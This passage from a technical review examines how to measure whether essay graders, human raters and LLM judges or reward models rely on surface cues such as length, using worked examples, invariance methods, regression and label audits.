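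The right check also depends on how the cue and the label came to be associated. Veitch and colleagues show that the comparison within labels can again be the right check when the text causes the label but the cue and the label are associated only because of how the sample was selected.

Developers can penalise violations of either condition during training, but choosing the wrong condition may do harm. To make essay marks uncorrelated with length overall, a grader that gives quality a weight of .6 would have to subtract .3 for each standard deviation of length, so the longer of two equally good essays would get a lower mark.

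Veitch and colleagues saw such an effect when they trained models to tell from a review whether the product was clothing. The product category shapes the text, so the within-category condition applies. Enforcing it made the models less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while enforcing the overall condition made them more sensitive. A judge that shows the right pattern may still not be invariant, because the pattern is necessary but not sufficient.

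The method needs data from only one environment, but the researcher must have recorded the cue. IRM has the opposite requirements.

### Accuracy where the cue agrees and disagrees

A simpler method is to split the items by whether the cue points to the right answer and report accuracy for each part. For example, graders A and B might each mark 600 essays and pass every essay with a mark above the mean. If quality, length and marks are normally distributed, length points to the right answer for 400 essays, which are either good and long or weak and short.

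| | Essays | Grader A correct | Grader B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length agrees with quality | 400 | 323 (81%) | 291 (73%) |
| Length disagrees with quality | 200 | 100 (50%) | 132 (66%) |
| All | 600 | 423 (70%) | 423 (70%) |

Where length and quality disagree, grader A does no better than a coin toss. The total conceals this completely.

Grader B also has a gap of about 7 points, even though it ignores length. Essays that are both good and long are on average better than essays that are good but short, so they are easier to pass. A gap in accuracy therefore proves cue reliance only if the items in the two groups are equally hard to judge. A second difficulty is that the cue and the truth disagree on fewer items when the link between them is stronger.

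Veitch and colleagues used a finer split on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a model has to classify as contradictory, entailed or neutral. Contradictory pairs often contain negation words such as "not". The researchers grouped the pairs by label and by whether they contained negation words, then reported accuracy in the worst group. Penalising the relation between predictions and negation words within each label raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

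### Doubts about learning from environments

Theoretical work soon showed how much IRM requires of the environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so small samples can't explain the failures they found.

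In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal stable predictor only if there are more training environments than varying features. With too few environments, its solution relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the ideal one. If length, headings, lists and bold type each varied separately, as style features on a leaderboard might, at least five environments would be necessary.

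The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to satisfying the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training data, yet get nearly every answer wrong when the correlations that vary across environments reverse.

The experiments of that period were also discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results. They also stressed that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This is a particular problem for IRM, whose penalty λ has to suit environments the developer has not yet seen. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training on new versions of the coloured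 digits, although using greyscale pictures again solved the problem.

Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote both the original paper on IRM and the critical comparison, now accepts that the evidence for the method was limited. There is also no set procedure for choosing environments. Random subsets of one collection don't differ enough, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

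### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for IRM. They tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots, with three ways of producing a misleading cue. In one, they inserted a token that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. On the book reviews, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% with ordinary training when the cue reversed, and from 75.8% to 67.2% with IRM.

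In all nine combinations, IRM did better after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but worse while the cue still held, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments to vary one known cue and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They note that earlier language studies had also found IRM more useful with environments built around a known bias than with natural genres.

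Further tests used less artificial cues. In biographies, gender is linked to profession, and the texts were resampled so that this link held in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. When the link was reversed, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%.

The last test added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones.

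| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| No name added | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name disagrees with the review | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Pooled test result | 73.9 | 70.4 |

Ordinary training did better in the pooled result, but the separate rows show that its accuracy varied by about 30 points depending on the name, compared with 5.5 for IRM. IRM was more stable, but it was also 4.3 points less accurate on reviews without an added name.

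Work on reward models also uses invariance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Veitch and colleagues' definition and requires an answer's reward to stay the same if only its length changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average reward for mathematical answers was nearly the same at every length, with a standard deviation of .03. The check covered only answers marked as preferred, which keeps the label constant, as Veitch and colleagues' first condition requires. The result means little on its own, because a model that gave every answer the same reward would vary even less with length.

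Errors that all the labels share are harder to deal with. *CoLD* (2025) describes a correction for models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The correction estimates the effect of a step's length during training and subtracts it from the final score. The paper acknowledges that the training labels favour wordy steps and that unbiased labels are practically impossible to obtain. If labels favour wordiness to the same degree in every environment, comparing environments will not reveal the bias.

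The same limit applies to Lopez-Paz's proposal for language models, which he has sketched but not tested. A model would answer a question from several perspectives, for example assessing a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, and keep only what the answers have in common. Lopez-Paz concedes that this can expose the influence of a particular framing but not mistakes found throughout the model's training text. To find those, he suggests consulting other models, retrieving documents or running experiments.

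## Is relying on an informative cue a fault?

IRM made Grunenwald and colleagues' classifiers more stable, but lowered their accuracy by about 2 to 12 points when the misleading cue still predicted the label. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether using the cue was a fault.

The answer differs among the four approaches, as grader A's weight of .4 on length shows. For Brunswik's followers, a judge has only cues to go on and length is a valid one, so grader A can be at fault only for giving it the wrong weight. West and Kenny call any influence on a judgement other than the truth a bias, yet by their own calculation this bias accounts for .20 of grader A's achievement of .60. Researchers who demand invariance count the whole .4 as a defect, because they hold that padding an essay should never change its mark.

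### How people use context when the evidence is weak

People tend to believe what others tell them, and psychologists who study lie detection have often treated this "truth bias" as an error. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested another explanation in *Inferring Others’ Hidden Thoughts*. Most statements are true, so believing a speaker may be a sensible guess when the speaker's behaviour gives no clue to whether they are lying.

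Eighty people judged players of a trivia game, all of whom denied having cheated. The researchers had invented the game and the players, so they could control how informative each behaviour was.

1. In the training phase, participants learned about four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice or pauses in mid-sentence. For each behaviour they judged 40 players as honest or lying, and found out each time whether they were right. The share of honest players among those who showed a behaviour was between 20% and 80%.
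2. The researchers then told some participants that the game was hard, so most players must have cheated. They told the others that it was easy, so most denials were honest.
3. In the test phase, participants judged 80 new players from one behaviour each, without feedback.

When the behaviour was uninformative (50%), participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of the players honest, and those who thought it was hard judged 41% honest. This 26-point gap shrank as the behaviour became a better sign of either honesty or lying. Street and colleagues interpret this as a Brunswikian pattern, in which people give one cue more weight when the others are less informative.

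An ideal judge would also use context less as the behaviour became more informative, but would never ignore it. Suppose 60% of players are honest in one context and 40% in another. If a behaviour is uninformative, the chance that a player is honest stays at 60% or 40%, a gap of 20 points. If 80% of the players who showed a behaviour in training were honest, Bayes' rule gives 86% or 73%, a gap of 13 points.

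Street and colleagues compared a Bayesian model of this kind, in which people blend the two sources, with one in which people use only the more informative source. The Bayesian model fitted the pooled data somewhat better, with a typical error of 6.8 points against 9.4, but the difference was not significant. The two models fitted individual participants about equally well. We therefore know that the influence of context varied with the quality of the other evidence, but not whether people blended the two sources or switched between them.

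The results also show how often participants answered "honest", not how often they were right. Street and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive judgements need not be accurate.

### When length deserves some weight

The same reasoning applies to a grader with an unclear view of quality. Suppose it perceives P = T + error, where the error has variance v and is unrelated to quality or length. If length has a correlation of ρ with quality, the linear rule with the smallest mean squared error is:

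estimate of T = [(1 − ρ²)·P + v·ρ·L] ÷ (1 − ρ² + v)

Length gets no weight if the grader perceives quality perfectly (v = 0) or if length is uninformative (ρ = 0). Otherwise, ignoring length makes the marks less accurate. The table shows the best weights for ρ = .5 and compares their error with that of the best rule that ignores length.

| Variance of the error in perceiving quality | Weight of perceived quality | Weight of length | Mean squared error with length | Mean squared error without length |
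|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| .25 | .75 | .13 | .19 | .20 |
| 1 | .43 | .29 | .43 | .50 |
| 3 | .20 | .40 | .60 | .75 |

If we treat the noise in grader B's marks as error in perceiving quality, the error variance is .64 ÷ .36 = 1.78. Giving length the best weight would raise B's achievement from .60 to .69. Grader A perceives quality less clearly, with an error variance of .52 ÷ .16 = 3.25. Its best rule would give length about twice the weight of perceived quality, but A weights them equally. By this standard A relies on length too little, although correcting this would raise its achievement only from .60 to about .63. A appeared to overweight length in the lens model analysis because that analysis used the best weights for a grader who perceives every cue exactly.

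This may partly explain why, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports, models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. A model trained only to minimise error on such data should learn those shortcuts.

But the calculation justifies giving the cue only a particular weight, and a model may give it more. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictive value from its *availability*, meaning whatever leads a model to use the feature more than that value warrants, such as being easy to extract. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear models overused available features more than linear models did, and greater depth increased the overuse.

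Removing the influence of an informative cue can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected judges' rankings for length and measured how well they then identified the best candidates. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, length correlated at .79 with those scores, and the correction lowered the recovery rate from .52 to .43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the recovery rate fell from .58 to .52. The correction helped on LLM-Bar, where the human labels did not share the judge's preference for length.

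These results fit the calculation, but the evidence that the correction did harm is limited. The SummEval comparison covered only 20 articles. Nectar's gold labels are rankings by GPT-4, which itself ranks more detailed answers higher, so even a correction that removed a real bias could have lowered the score on Nectar. The SummEval scores are a better guide to whether the correction did harm if longer summaries were better because they contained more information, as Hu and colleagues' account of length would suggest.

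### Who decides what counts as surface?

So far we have assumed that length is not part of quality. Invariance tests also need this kind of assumption. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes them as changing a property that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant to the label. Other people may disagree with the analyst.

The three annotators who checked Chen and colleagues' edits, for example, agreed about some supposedly neutral changes but not about others.

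| Type of edit | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.00 |
| Register, such as a more formal style | .98 |
| Word order | .97 |
| Padding | .69 |
| Elaboration | .40 |

An elaboration adds a clause that restates something already in the sentence, for example by changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". After Chen and colleagues filtered out phrases that asserted something new, one annotator still thought that 32 of 46 length edits changed the claim, while the other two annotators almost never thought so. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the annotator agreed with the others on 88% of the main batch.

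The instructions had not specified whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. Hiring more annotators could show how common each reading is, but someone would still have to decide which one the criterion should follow. Chen and colleagues later added a rule that such more precise descriptions are neutral, but they did not apply it to the labels already collected.

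The criterion also matters for the other edits. Chen and colleagues point out that a change of register is neutral when a judge assesses whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but not when it assesses tone. Padding might likewise be neutral in a test of factual correctness but a defect in an essay that should be concise. The 2026 models that penalised padding in Lukassen and colleagues' tests may have been applying a reasonable standard of good writing.

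Sometimes a cue that researchers call spurious helps to determine the right answer. Removing the word "not" from a contradictory pair of sentences, for example, can make the pair consistent, so a judge that ignored such cues would make mistakes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that the label depends on are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones.

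A correlation between a feature and the label doesn't show whether changing the feature would change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even though changing it would leave the label the same. A feature can also be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject to identify the correlations that threaten a system's reliability.

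*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it would not generalise to new data (44% of papers), it was irrelevant to the task (36%), it was harmful (28%), or a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. None of the four reasons is that the correlation makes a model less accurate on its present data.

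### Error now, error later and fairness

Relying on a cue can lead to more mistakes on the present essays, more mistakes when conditions change, or unfair treatment of particular essays. A rule can avoid the first problem but still have the other two. An example is grader B with the best weight for length added, called the combined rule below.

The combined rule has a lower present error than grader B. If the pass mark is at the mean, it judges 74% of essays correctly, compared with 70% for B. By this standard, relying on length would be a fault only if a different weight on length produced fewer errors. Researchers can test this by comparing weights on a fresh sample from the same source, provided that the gold labels don't already reflect a preference for length.

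That condition is hard to check. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. The classifiers reproduced 67% of the human votes on chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a public dataset. Chen and colleagues could not establish whether this was because the voters preferred longer answers. People also have to choose what the marks should measure before they can count errors.

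The combined rule is riskier if the relation between length and quality may change. When grader B's marks are rescaled to minimise their mean squared error, the combined rule has a smaller error than B only while the correlation between length and quality stays above about .27. If the correlation fell to zero, the combined rule's error would rise from .53 to .77, while B's would stay at .64.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Once a cue provides no further information about the truth, a predictor's error equals the error it would have with the cue's influence averaged out, plus the variance the cue adds to its predictions. For the combined rule, these two terms are .65 and .12. The proof applies only to cues that have become uninformative, and the paper notes that features affected by a change may still carry some valid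 information.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), models choosing between answers to questions about images tended to prefer the more informative answer. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than chance when it was wrong in half of them.

Researchers judging this risk for an essay grader would need to know how informative length will be in the essays it will mark, including those by pupils who know that length counts. They would also have to decide how much current accuracy to give up for protection against the risk. Someone who cared only about average error would keep the combined rule unless the chance of the correlation falling to zero exceeded about 45%. An examination board that could not accept one disastrous year might drop the rule at a much lower probability.

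Fairness concerns the individual essay, and by that standard the combined rule does badly even if nothing changes. The table shows how often an essay passes when its quality and length are each one standard deviation from the mean.

| Essay | Grader B | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 77% | 95% |
| Good and short | 77% | 44% |
| Weak and long | 23% | 56% |
| Weak and short | 23% | 5% |

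The combined rule makes fewer mistakes overall, but a weak long essay is more likely to pass than a good short one. Participants in Street and colleagues' study treated players similarly. An honest player could lose credibility because of what others had supposedly done.

Padding essays, or comparing essays of equal quality, would show how large the disadvantage is, but no experiment can determine whether it is acceptable. Somebody estimating the average standard of a school's essays might accept it for greater accuracy, but an examiner deciding whether a particular pupil passes has good reason not to. Avoiding it would give that examiner about four more wrong results in every 100 essays.

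## Can observed judgements alone separate accuracy from cue reliance?

To measure how much its grader relies on length, an examination board can pad some essays and have them marked again, or it can regress existing marks on quality and length. The regression takes much less work, but researchers disagree about whether it measures reliance at all.

*CoLD* takes the stricter view that the effect of length alone "cannot be directly computed from observational data", but many researchers compute it that way. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), a paper on getting models to write to a required length, regresses a judge's scores on length and on the model and method that produced each text. It then sets the length term to zero and treats the resulting scores as free of length bias. *CoLD* derives its own correction by fitting a model to existing, biased labels, so it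 also depends on assumptions about how those labels arose.

The regression gives the right answers for graders A and B, but only under ideal conditions that real data seldom meet.

### Noisy measures of quality

Suppose the gold label equals quality plus a random error, and has a reliability of .8. This means that 80% of the variance in the labels comes from real differences in quality. Quality has a variance of 1, so the labels have a variance of 1.25 and the error has a variance of .25. For grader B, the calculation goes as follows:

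1. The error is unrelated to everything else, so the labels have the same covariances as quality itself: .5 with length and .6 with B's marks.
2. Length has a variance of 1 and a covariance of .3 with B's marks.
3. The truth force t and the cue force b must reproduce both covariances with the marks, so 1.25t + .5b = .6 and .5t + b = .3.
4. The solution is t = .45 and b = .075.
5. The labels have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the truth force per standard deviation is .45 × 1.12 = .50.

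Grader B now appears to favour length slightly, although padding an essay would not raise a pupil's mark. When two essays have the same label, the longer one is better on average, because labels contain error and longer essays tend to be better. Grader B responds to this difference in quality, and the regression attributes the response to length. For the same reason, Grader A's cue force rises from .40 to .45 and its truth force falls from .40 to .34.

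Collecting more essays makes the mistake more convincing, because B's false cue force becomes more likely to be statistically significant. It would be significant roughly half the time with about 600 essays, and almost every time with the 24,728 essays in ASAP 2.0.

Measuring the error solves this problem. If two raters mark every essay independently, the covariance between their marks equals the variance of quality. Replacing 1.25 with 1 in the first equation then gives the correct values, t = .60 and b = 0. But the correction needs an accurate reliability. A board that assumed .9 instead of the true .8 would still find a cue force of .04 for grader B, and one that assumed .7 would conclude that B penalises length by .06.

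This problem may affect a well-known finding about human raters. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found that length influenced the marks of highly trained raters even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Proficiency is an imperfect measure of essay quality, so some of this effect could have appeared even if raters ignored length.

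### Gold labels that lean on the cue

Independent raters can also share a preference that their agreement does not reveal. Suppose they all give credit for length, so each label equals quality plus half of length. The labels have a variance of 1 + .25 + .5 = 1.75. Their covariance with the marks is .6 + (.5 × .6) = .90 for grader A and .6 + (.5 × .3) = .75 for grader B. Dividing by the standard deviation of the labels, 1.32, gives correlations of .68 for A and .57 for B. Grader A looks more accurate because it follows length, although the two graders are equally accurate.

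The truth-and-bias regression makes matters worse. Since quality equals the label minus half of length, we can rewrite the graders' rules in terms of the label:

- Grader A: .4(label − .5L) + .4L = .4 × label + .2L
- Grader B: .6(label − .5L) = .6 × label − .3L

Grader A's cue force falls to .2, and grader B appears to penalise length by .3. A board that wanted the least biased grader would choose A. Further analysis of the marks, labels and lengths could not correct this choice, because the data would be the same if the labels were right and B really did penalise length.

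#### Auditing the labels

Chen and colleagues also tested other public label sets with the kind of surface-only predictor that had reproduced the MT-Bench votes. The predictor took both answers in a pair as input and predicted which one was labelled as preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Surface-only predictor correct |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
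| RewardBench | Which answer the builders intended as better | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Which answer the builders intended as better | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Which answer the builders intended as better | 54.7% |

The abstract gives a range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no figure of this kind.

RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove one cue can introduce the opposite one. According to Chen and colleagues, its builders tried to keep the correct answers from being longer than the wrong ones. The correct answer is still longer in 40.3% of pairs, but always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so a reward model that had only learned to prefer brevity would score above chance. Chen and colleagues recommend copying the design of RM-Bench, which includes every pair at three levels of style.

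They also argue that the problem is easy to miss if the predictor sees only one answer at a time. The difference between single answers and pairs appears mostly because they correct the single-answer figures for chance but emphasise raw accuracy for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, moving from single answers to pairs raises the figure for MT-Bench from .30 to .35 and lowers the figure for RewardBench from .30 to .25.

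A surface cue can predict labels well even when the labels are unbiased. In our example, length correlates .5 with real quality. Always choosing the longer of two essays would agree with perfect labels in two thirds of pairs, almost exactly the 67% found on MT-Bench, and with the leaning labels in 77%. The audit still shows that a judge can reach that level on MT-Bench without reading the content of the answers, so a 67% score there is poor evidence of judgement.

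In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran a similar audit on eight benchmarks with a classifier that used only length. Its accuracy ranged from 49% on hh-rlhf to 96% on RewardBench 2. Chen and colleagues found 62.4% for RewardBench 2, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two teams must have selected the pairs or built their predictors differently. The audits agree better on MT-Bench, where length alone was right 62% of the time.

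A judge that relies on length can also look good on one benchmark and worse than chance on another, depending on whether length goes with the better or the worse answer. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately the one that looks better on the surface, choosing the shorter answer was right 80% of the time. The 50 language-model judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study averaged only 46% across both orders of the answers.

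A board that doubts its labels can have raters compare essays of equal length, or have writers produce good and bad essays at several lengths. It can also pad essays and compare the marks before and after, which needs no gold labels.

### Cues that nobody recorded

A third, hypothetical grader rewards rare words instead of length. Its rule is J = .4T + .4V + noise, where V is the share of rare words and the noise has variance .52. V correlates .5 with quality, and it is related to length only because both correlate with quality. A board records length but doesn't think to count rare words.

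| | Grader B, length only | Rare-word grader, length only | Grader B, both cues | Rare-word grader, both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth force | .60 | .60 | .60 | .40 |
| Force of length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force of rare words | – | – | 0 | .40 |
| C in the lens model | .54 | .54 | .50 | .39 |

When length is the only recorded cue, the rare-word grader is indistinguishable from grader B, even though a third of its truth force comes from a cue that pupils could exploit with a thesaurus. The lens model's C is .54 for both graders, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

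An unrecorded cue can also make a grader seem to rely on a recorded one. Suppose longer essays contain more rare words even when they are no better, so the two cues correlate .55 instead of .25. A regression on quality and length then gives the rare-word grader a truth force of .52 and a length force of .16. Padding an essay with more text of the same kind, without changing the share of rare words, would show that this grader does not rely on length. It would not reveal the grader's reliance on rare words, because an experiment tests only the cue the experimenter changes.

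Mukherjee and Sitaram faced this problem when they trained probes to predict the human labels from the internal states of the LLMBar judges. The probes were right 85% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The remaining signal may carry information about quality or about another surface feature, so they claim only that it survives the controls they measured.

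#### When a judge's own criteria don't explain its verdicts

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models acting as judges follow the criteria in their instructions. The models compared pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark with 500 difficult requests. They scored each pair for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues regressed the verdict on the five scores, first using the scores alone and then adding their squares and products, and kept the better fit.

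| Judge | Variance in verdicts that its own scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not faithfully apply their criteria. Unrecorded cues are one possible reason, but random noise would have the same effect. Grader B in the lens model example has no bias, yet even the long list of cues would leave 71% of the variance in its marks unexplained, almost the same as for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Unreadable answers may also contribute, since the study counts them as "no preference". Having each judge assess every pair twice would help, because variance that recurs cannot be random noise.

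A low figure doesn't rule out reliance on length either. The judges gave the five scores and the verdict in the same response, so a judge that preferred an answer for its length could have given it high scores on every criterion. If GPT-4o-mini did this, its scores would explain its verdicts well even though both reflected length. Most pairs of criteria correlated above .93, which is consistent with this explanation.

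### Cues that move together

Such high correlations also make it hard to estimate the weight of any one criterion. If five criteria all correlate .93 with one another, estimating one of their weights takes about 11 times as many verdicts as it would if they were uncorrelated. The same problem arises with essays if a board records both word count and character count. The regression can show that grader A gives the two a combined weight of .40, but not how that weight is divided between them. The truth force and C are hardly affected, because the two cues together still carry the same information.

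The truth force is harder to estimate when a cue is strongly correlated with quality. Even with perfect labels, if the correlation between length and quality rises from .50 to .95, a board needs nearly eight times as many essays to estimate the two forces with the same precision. Errors in the labels also distort the estimates far more at the higher correlation. The table shows the estimates a regression would give for grader B, whose real cue force is zero, if the labels had a reliability of .8.

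| Correlation between length and quality | Apparent truth force | Apparent cue force |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .08 |
| .80 | .40 | .20 |
| .95 | .19 | .41 |

In the last row, a grader that responds only to quality seems to rely mainly on length.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by constructing items on which the features vary separately. Psychologists have long done so with human experts. In a dissertation summarised on K-State's page *Ruth Phelps, Ph.D*, livestock judges assessed hypothetical breeding pigs from verbal descriptions on 11 dimensions, and used 9 to 11 pieces of information. They also judged pigs from photographs, where a researcher has to accept whatever combinations of features the animals have. A board that writes or edits essays to separate length from quality is already running an experiment rather than only observing judgements.

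### Narrow samples

Many statistics that seem to describe a judge also depend on which items it judged. Suppose a board checks graders A and B only on essays of above-average quality.

| | All essays | Above-average essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, both graders | .60 | .41 |
| Correlation of length with quality | .50 | .33 |
| Cue use, grader A | .60 | .51 |
| Cue use, grader B | .30 | .14 |
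| Truth force and cue force, grader A | .40 and .40 | .40 and .40 |
| Truth force and cue force, grader B | .60 and 0 | .60 and 0 |

The graders have not changed, but every correlation is lower because the essays differ less in quality. The truth and cue forces stay the same as long as the board keeps the original units rather than rescaling the smaller sample to a variance of 1. This is an advantage of regression weights over correlations.

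The advantage disappears if the board selects essays by their marks. If it examines only essays that grader A passed, with the pass mark at the mean, both of A's forces fall from .40 to .21. A's reliance is still .40, but the sample excludes the short essays that failed. The board should therefore sample essays before knowing their marks.

#### Reliability statistics that describe the items

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with statistics borrowed from educational testing. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a ten-point checklist for each question. Zhu constructed the answers to contain known points from the checklist, so the gold labels had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each point was present, and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers.

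Three of these statistics need no gold labels. KR-20 measures how consistently the ten checklist points rank the answers. The dependability index compares the distance of scores from the pass mark with the error in those scores. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result from a much longer checklist of the same kind. Zhu calculated each statistic for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free gold labels. The table uses a pass mark of five points.

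| | Judge's verdicts | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .52 | .52 |
| Dependability index | .60 | .54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .81 | .78 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | .93 | 1.00 |

On KR-20, a measure of reliability, a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, and it would have scored lower on two other measures. When Zhu ran simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68. Zhu criticises a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues for treating reliability below .7 as a sign that a model cannot serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on the answers being judged.

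The match between the two KR-20 values was partly luck. Independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to about .47, but the judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it again. The data also come from one judge and only 13 questions with usable verdicts. The main point holds regardless, because a single judge following a single instruction provides no variation from which to estimate the judge's own contribution.

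Zhu recommends also calculating every such statistic on the gold labels and reporting how much the items differ. With gold labels, researchers can count the errors directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Without gold labels, researchers can vary the wording of the instruction to see how much the verdicts depend on it. Zhu describes such a study but did not carry it out.

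### Measuring the same judge both ways

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to estimate the same judge's cue reliance by regression and by experiment, then compare the results. No published study seems to do this with a measure of the truth included in the regression. Fleckenstein and colleagues combined a correlational and an experimental study, but the judges were trained raters in the first and trainee teachers in the second.

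The closest evidence comes from Reber and colleagues, who measured the effect of a given feature on reward models' scores in two ways. They compared the scores of existing answers with and without the feature, then applied their own method, which rewrites each answer twice, to the same models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than the rewriting method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

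The simple comparison has no term for the truth, so it measures cue use. The results show that cue use can greatly exceed cue reliance, not that regression fails when it includes a good measure of quality.

One of their tests could have provided the missing comparison. They resampled 9,374 film reviews to strengthen the association between length and positive sentiment, then ran a sentiment classifier on them. The apparent effect of length grew in the simple comparison but stayed near zero with two rewrites. The reviews already had sentiment labels, which are the truth in this task, so adding them to a regression would have shown whether the regression also estimated an effect near zero.

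Mukherjee and Sitaram make a related comparison inside 41 judges. They ranked the components using *direct logit attribution*, a common method that estimates each component's contribution to the verdict from a recorded run of the model. They then compared this with a ranking obtained by disabling components and observing the verdict. The rank correlation was only .31. Their explanation is that 82% of the biased effect passed through other components, which the attribution method doesn't measure. This is evidence against one observational method, but it doesn't test regressions on the judgements themselves.

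A direct comparison for an essay grader could proceed as follows:

1. Collect essays across the full range of quality and length, without looking at the grader's marks.
2. Have at least two raters mark each essay independently, and record length and other likely cues.
3. Regress the grader's marks on quality and length, with and without a correction for errors in the ratings.
4. Pad some of the same essays and shorten others, and have people who don't know which version is the original check that the quality is unchanged.
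5. Have the grader mark both versions, and the originals a second time.
6. Compare the cue force with the change in marks for each standard deviation of length.

With a reliability of .8 and no correction, the study would need about 1,200 essays for an 80% chance of detecting grader B's false cue force of .075. A regression estimate of cue force well above the experimental result would point to noisy ratings or an unrecorded cue that is correlated with length. An estimate well below it would suggest that the raters give credit for length. These errors can cancel out, so the two methods could agree on one set of essays even if the regression was unsound.

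The experiment also has a weak point, its fourth step. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that rewriting an answer to make it longer may change its fluency or style, while existing answers of different lengths may not be equally good. If padding lowered an essay's quality by a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment would estimate grader A's reliance at .36 and make grader B appear to penalise length by .06. This is a practical concern, because Chen and colleagues' annotators could not agree on which length edits were neutral. Raters still have an easier task in an experiment than in a regression, because they only have to decide whether an edit changed the quality, not how good every essay is.

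## What must stay stable for a decomposition to carry over

An examination board may correctly measure how much its grader relied on length in last year's essays and want to apply the result to next year's. Some quantities in the lens model and the truth-and-bias model describe the grader, and these can carry over. Others describe the essays. Many depend on both, so they can change even if the grader doesn't.

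### Two fixed rules in three schools

Suppose the correlation between quality (T) and length (L) is .5 in one school, 0 in a second and −.5 in a third, where weaker writers tend to write more. Quality and length have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in all three. In every school, grader A's score is .4T + .4L + noise, and grader B's is .6T + noise.

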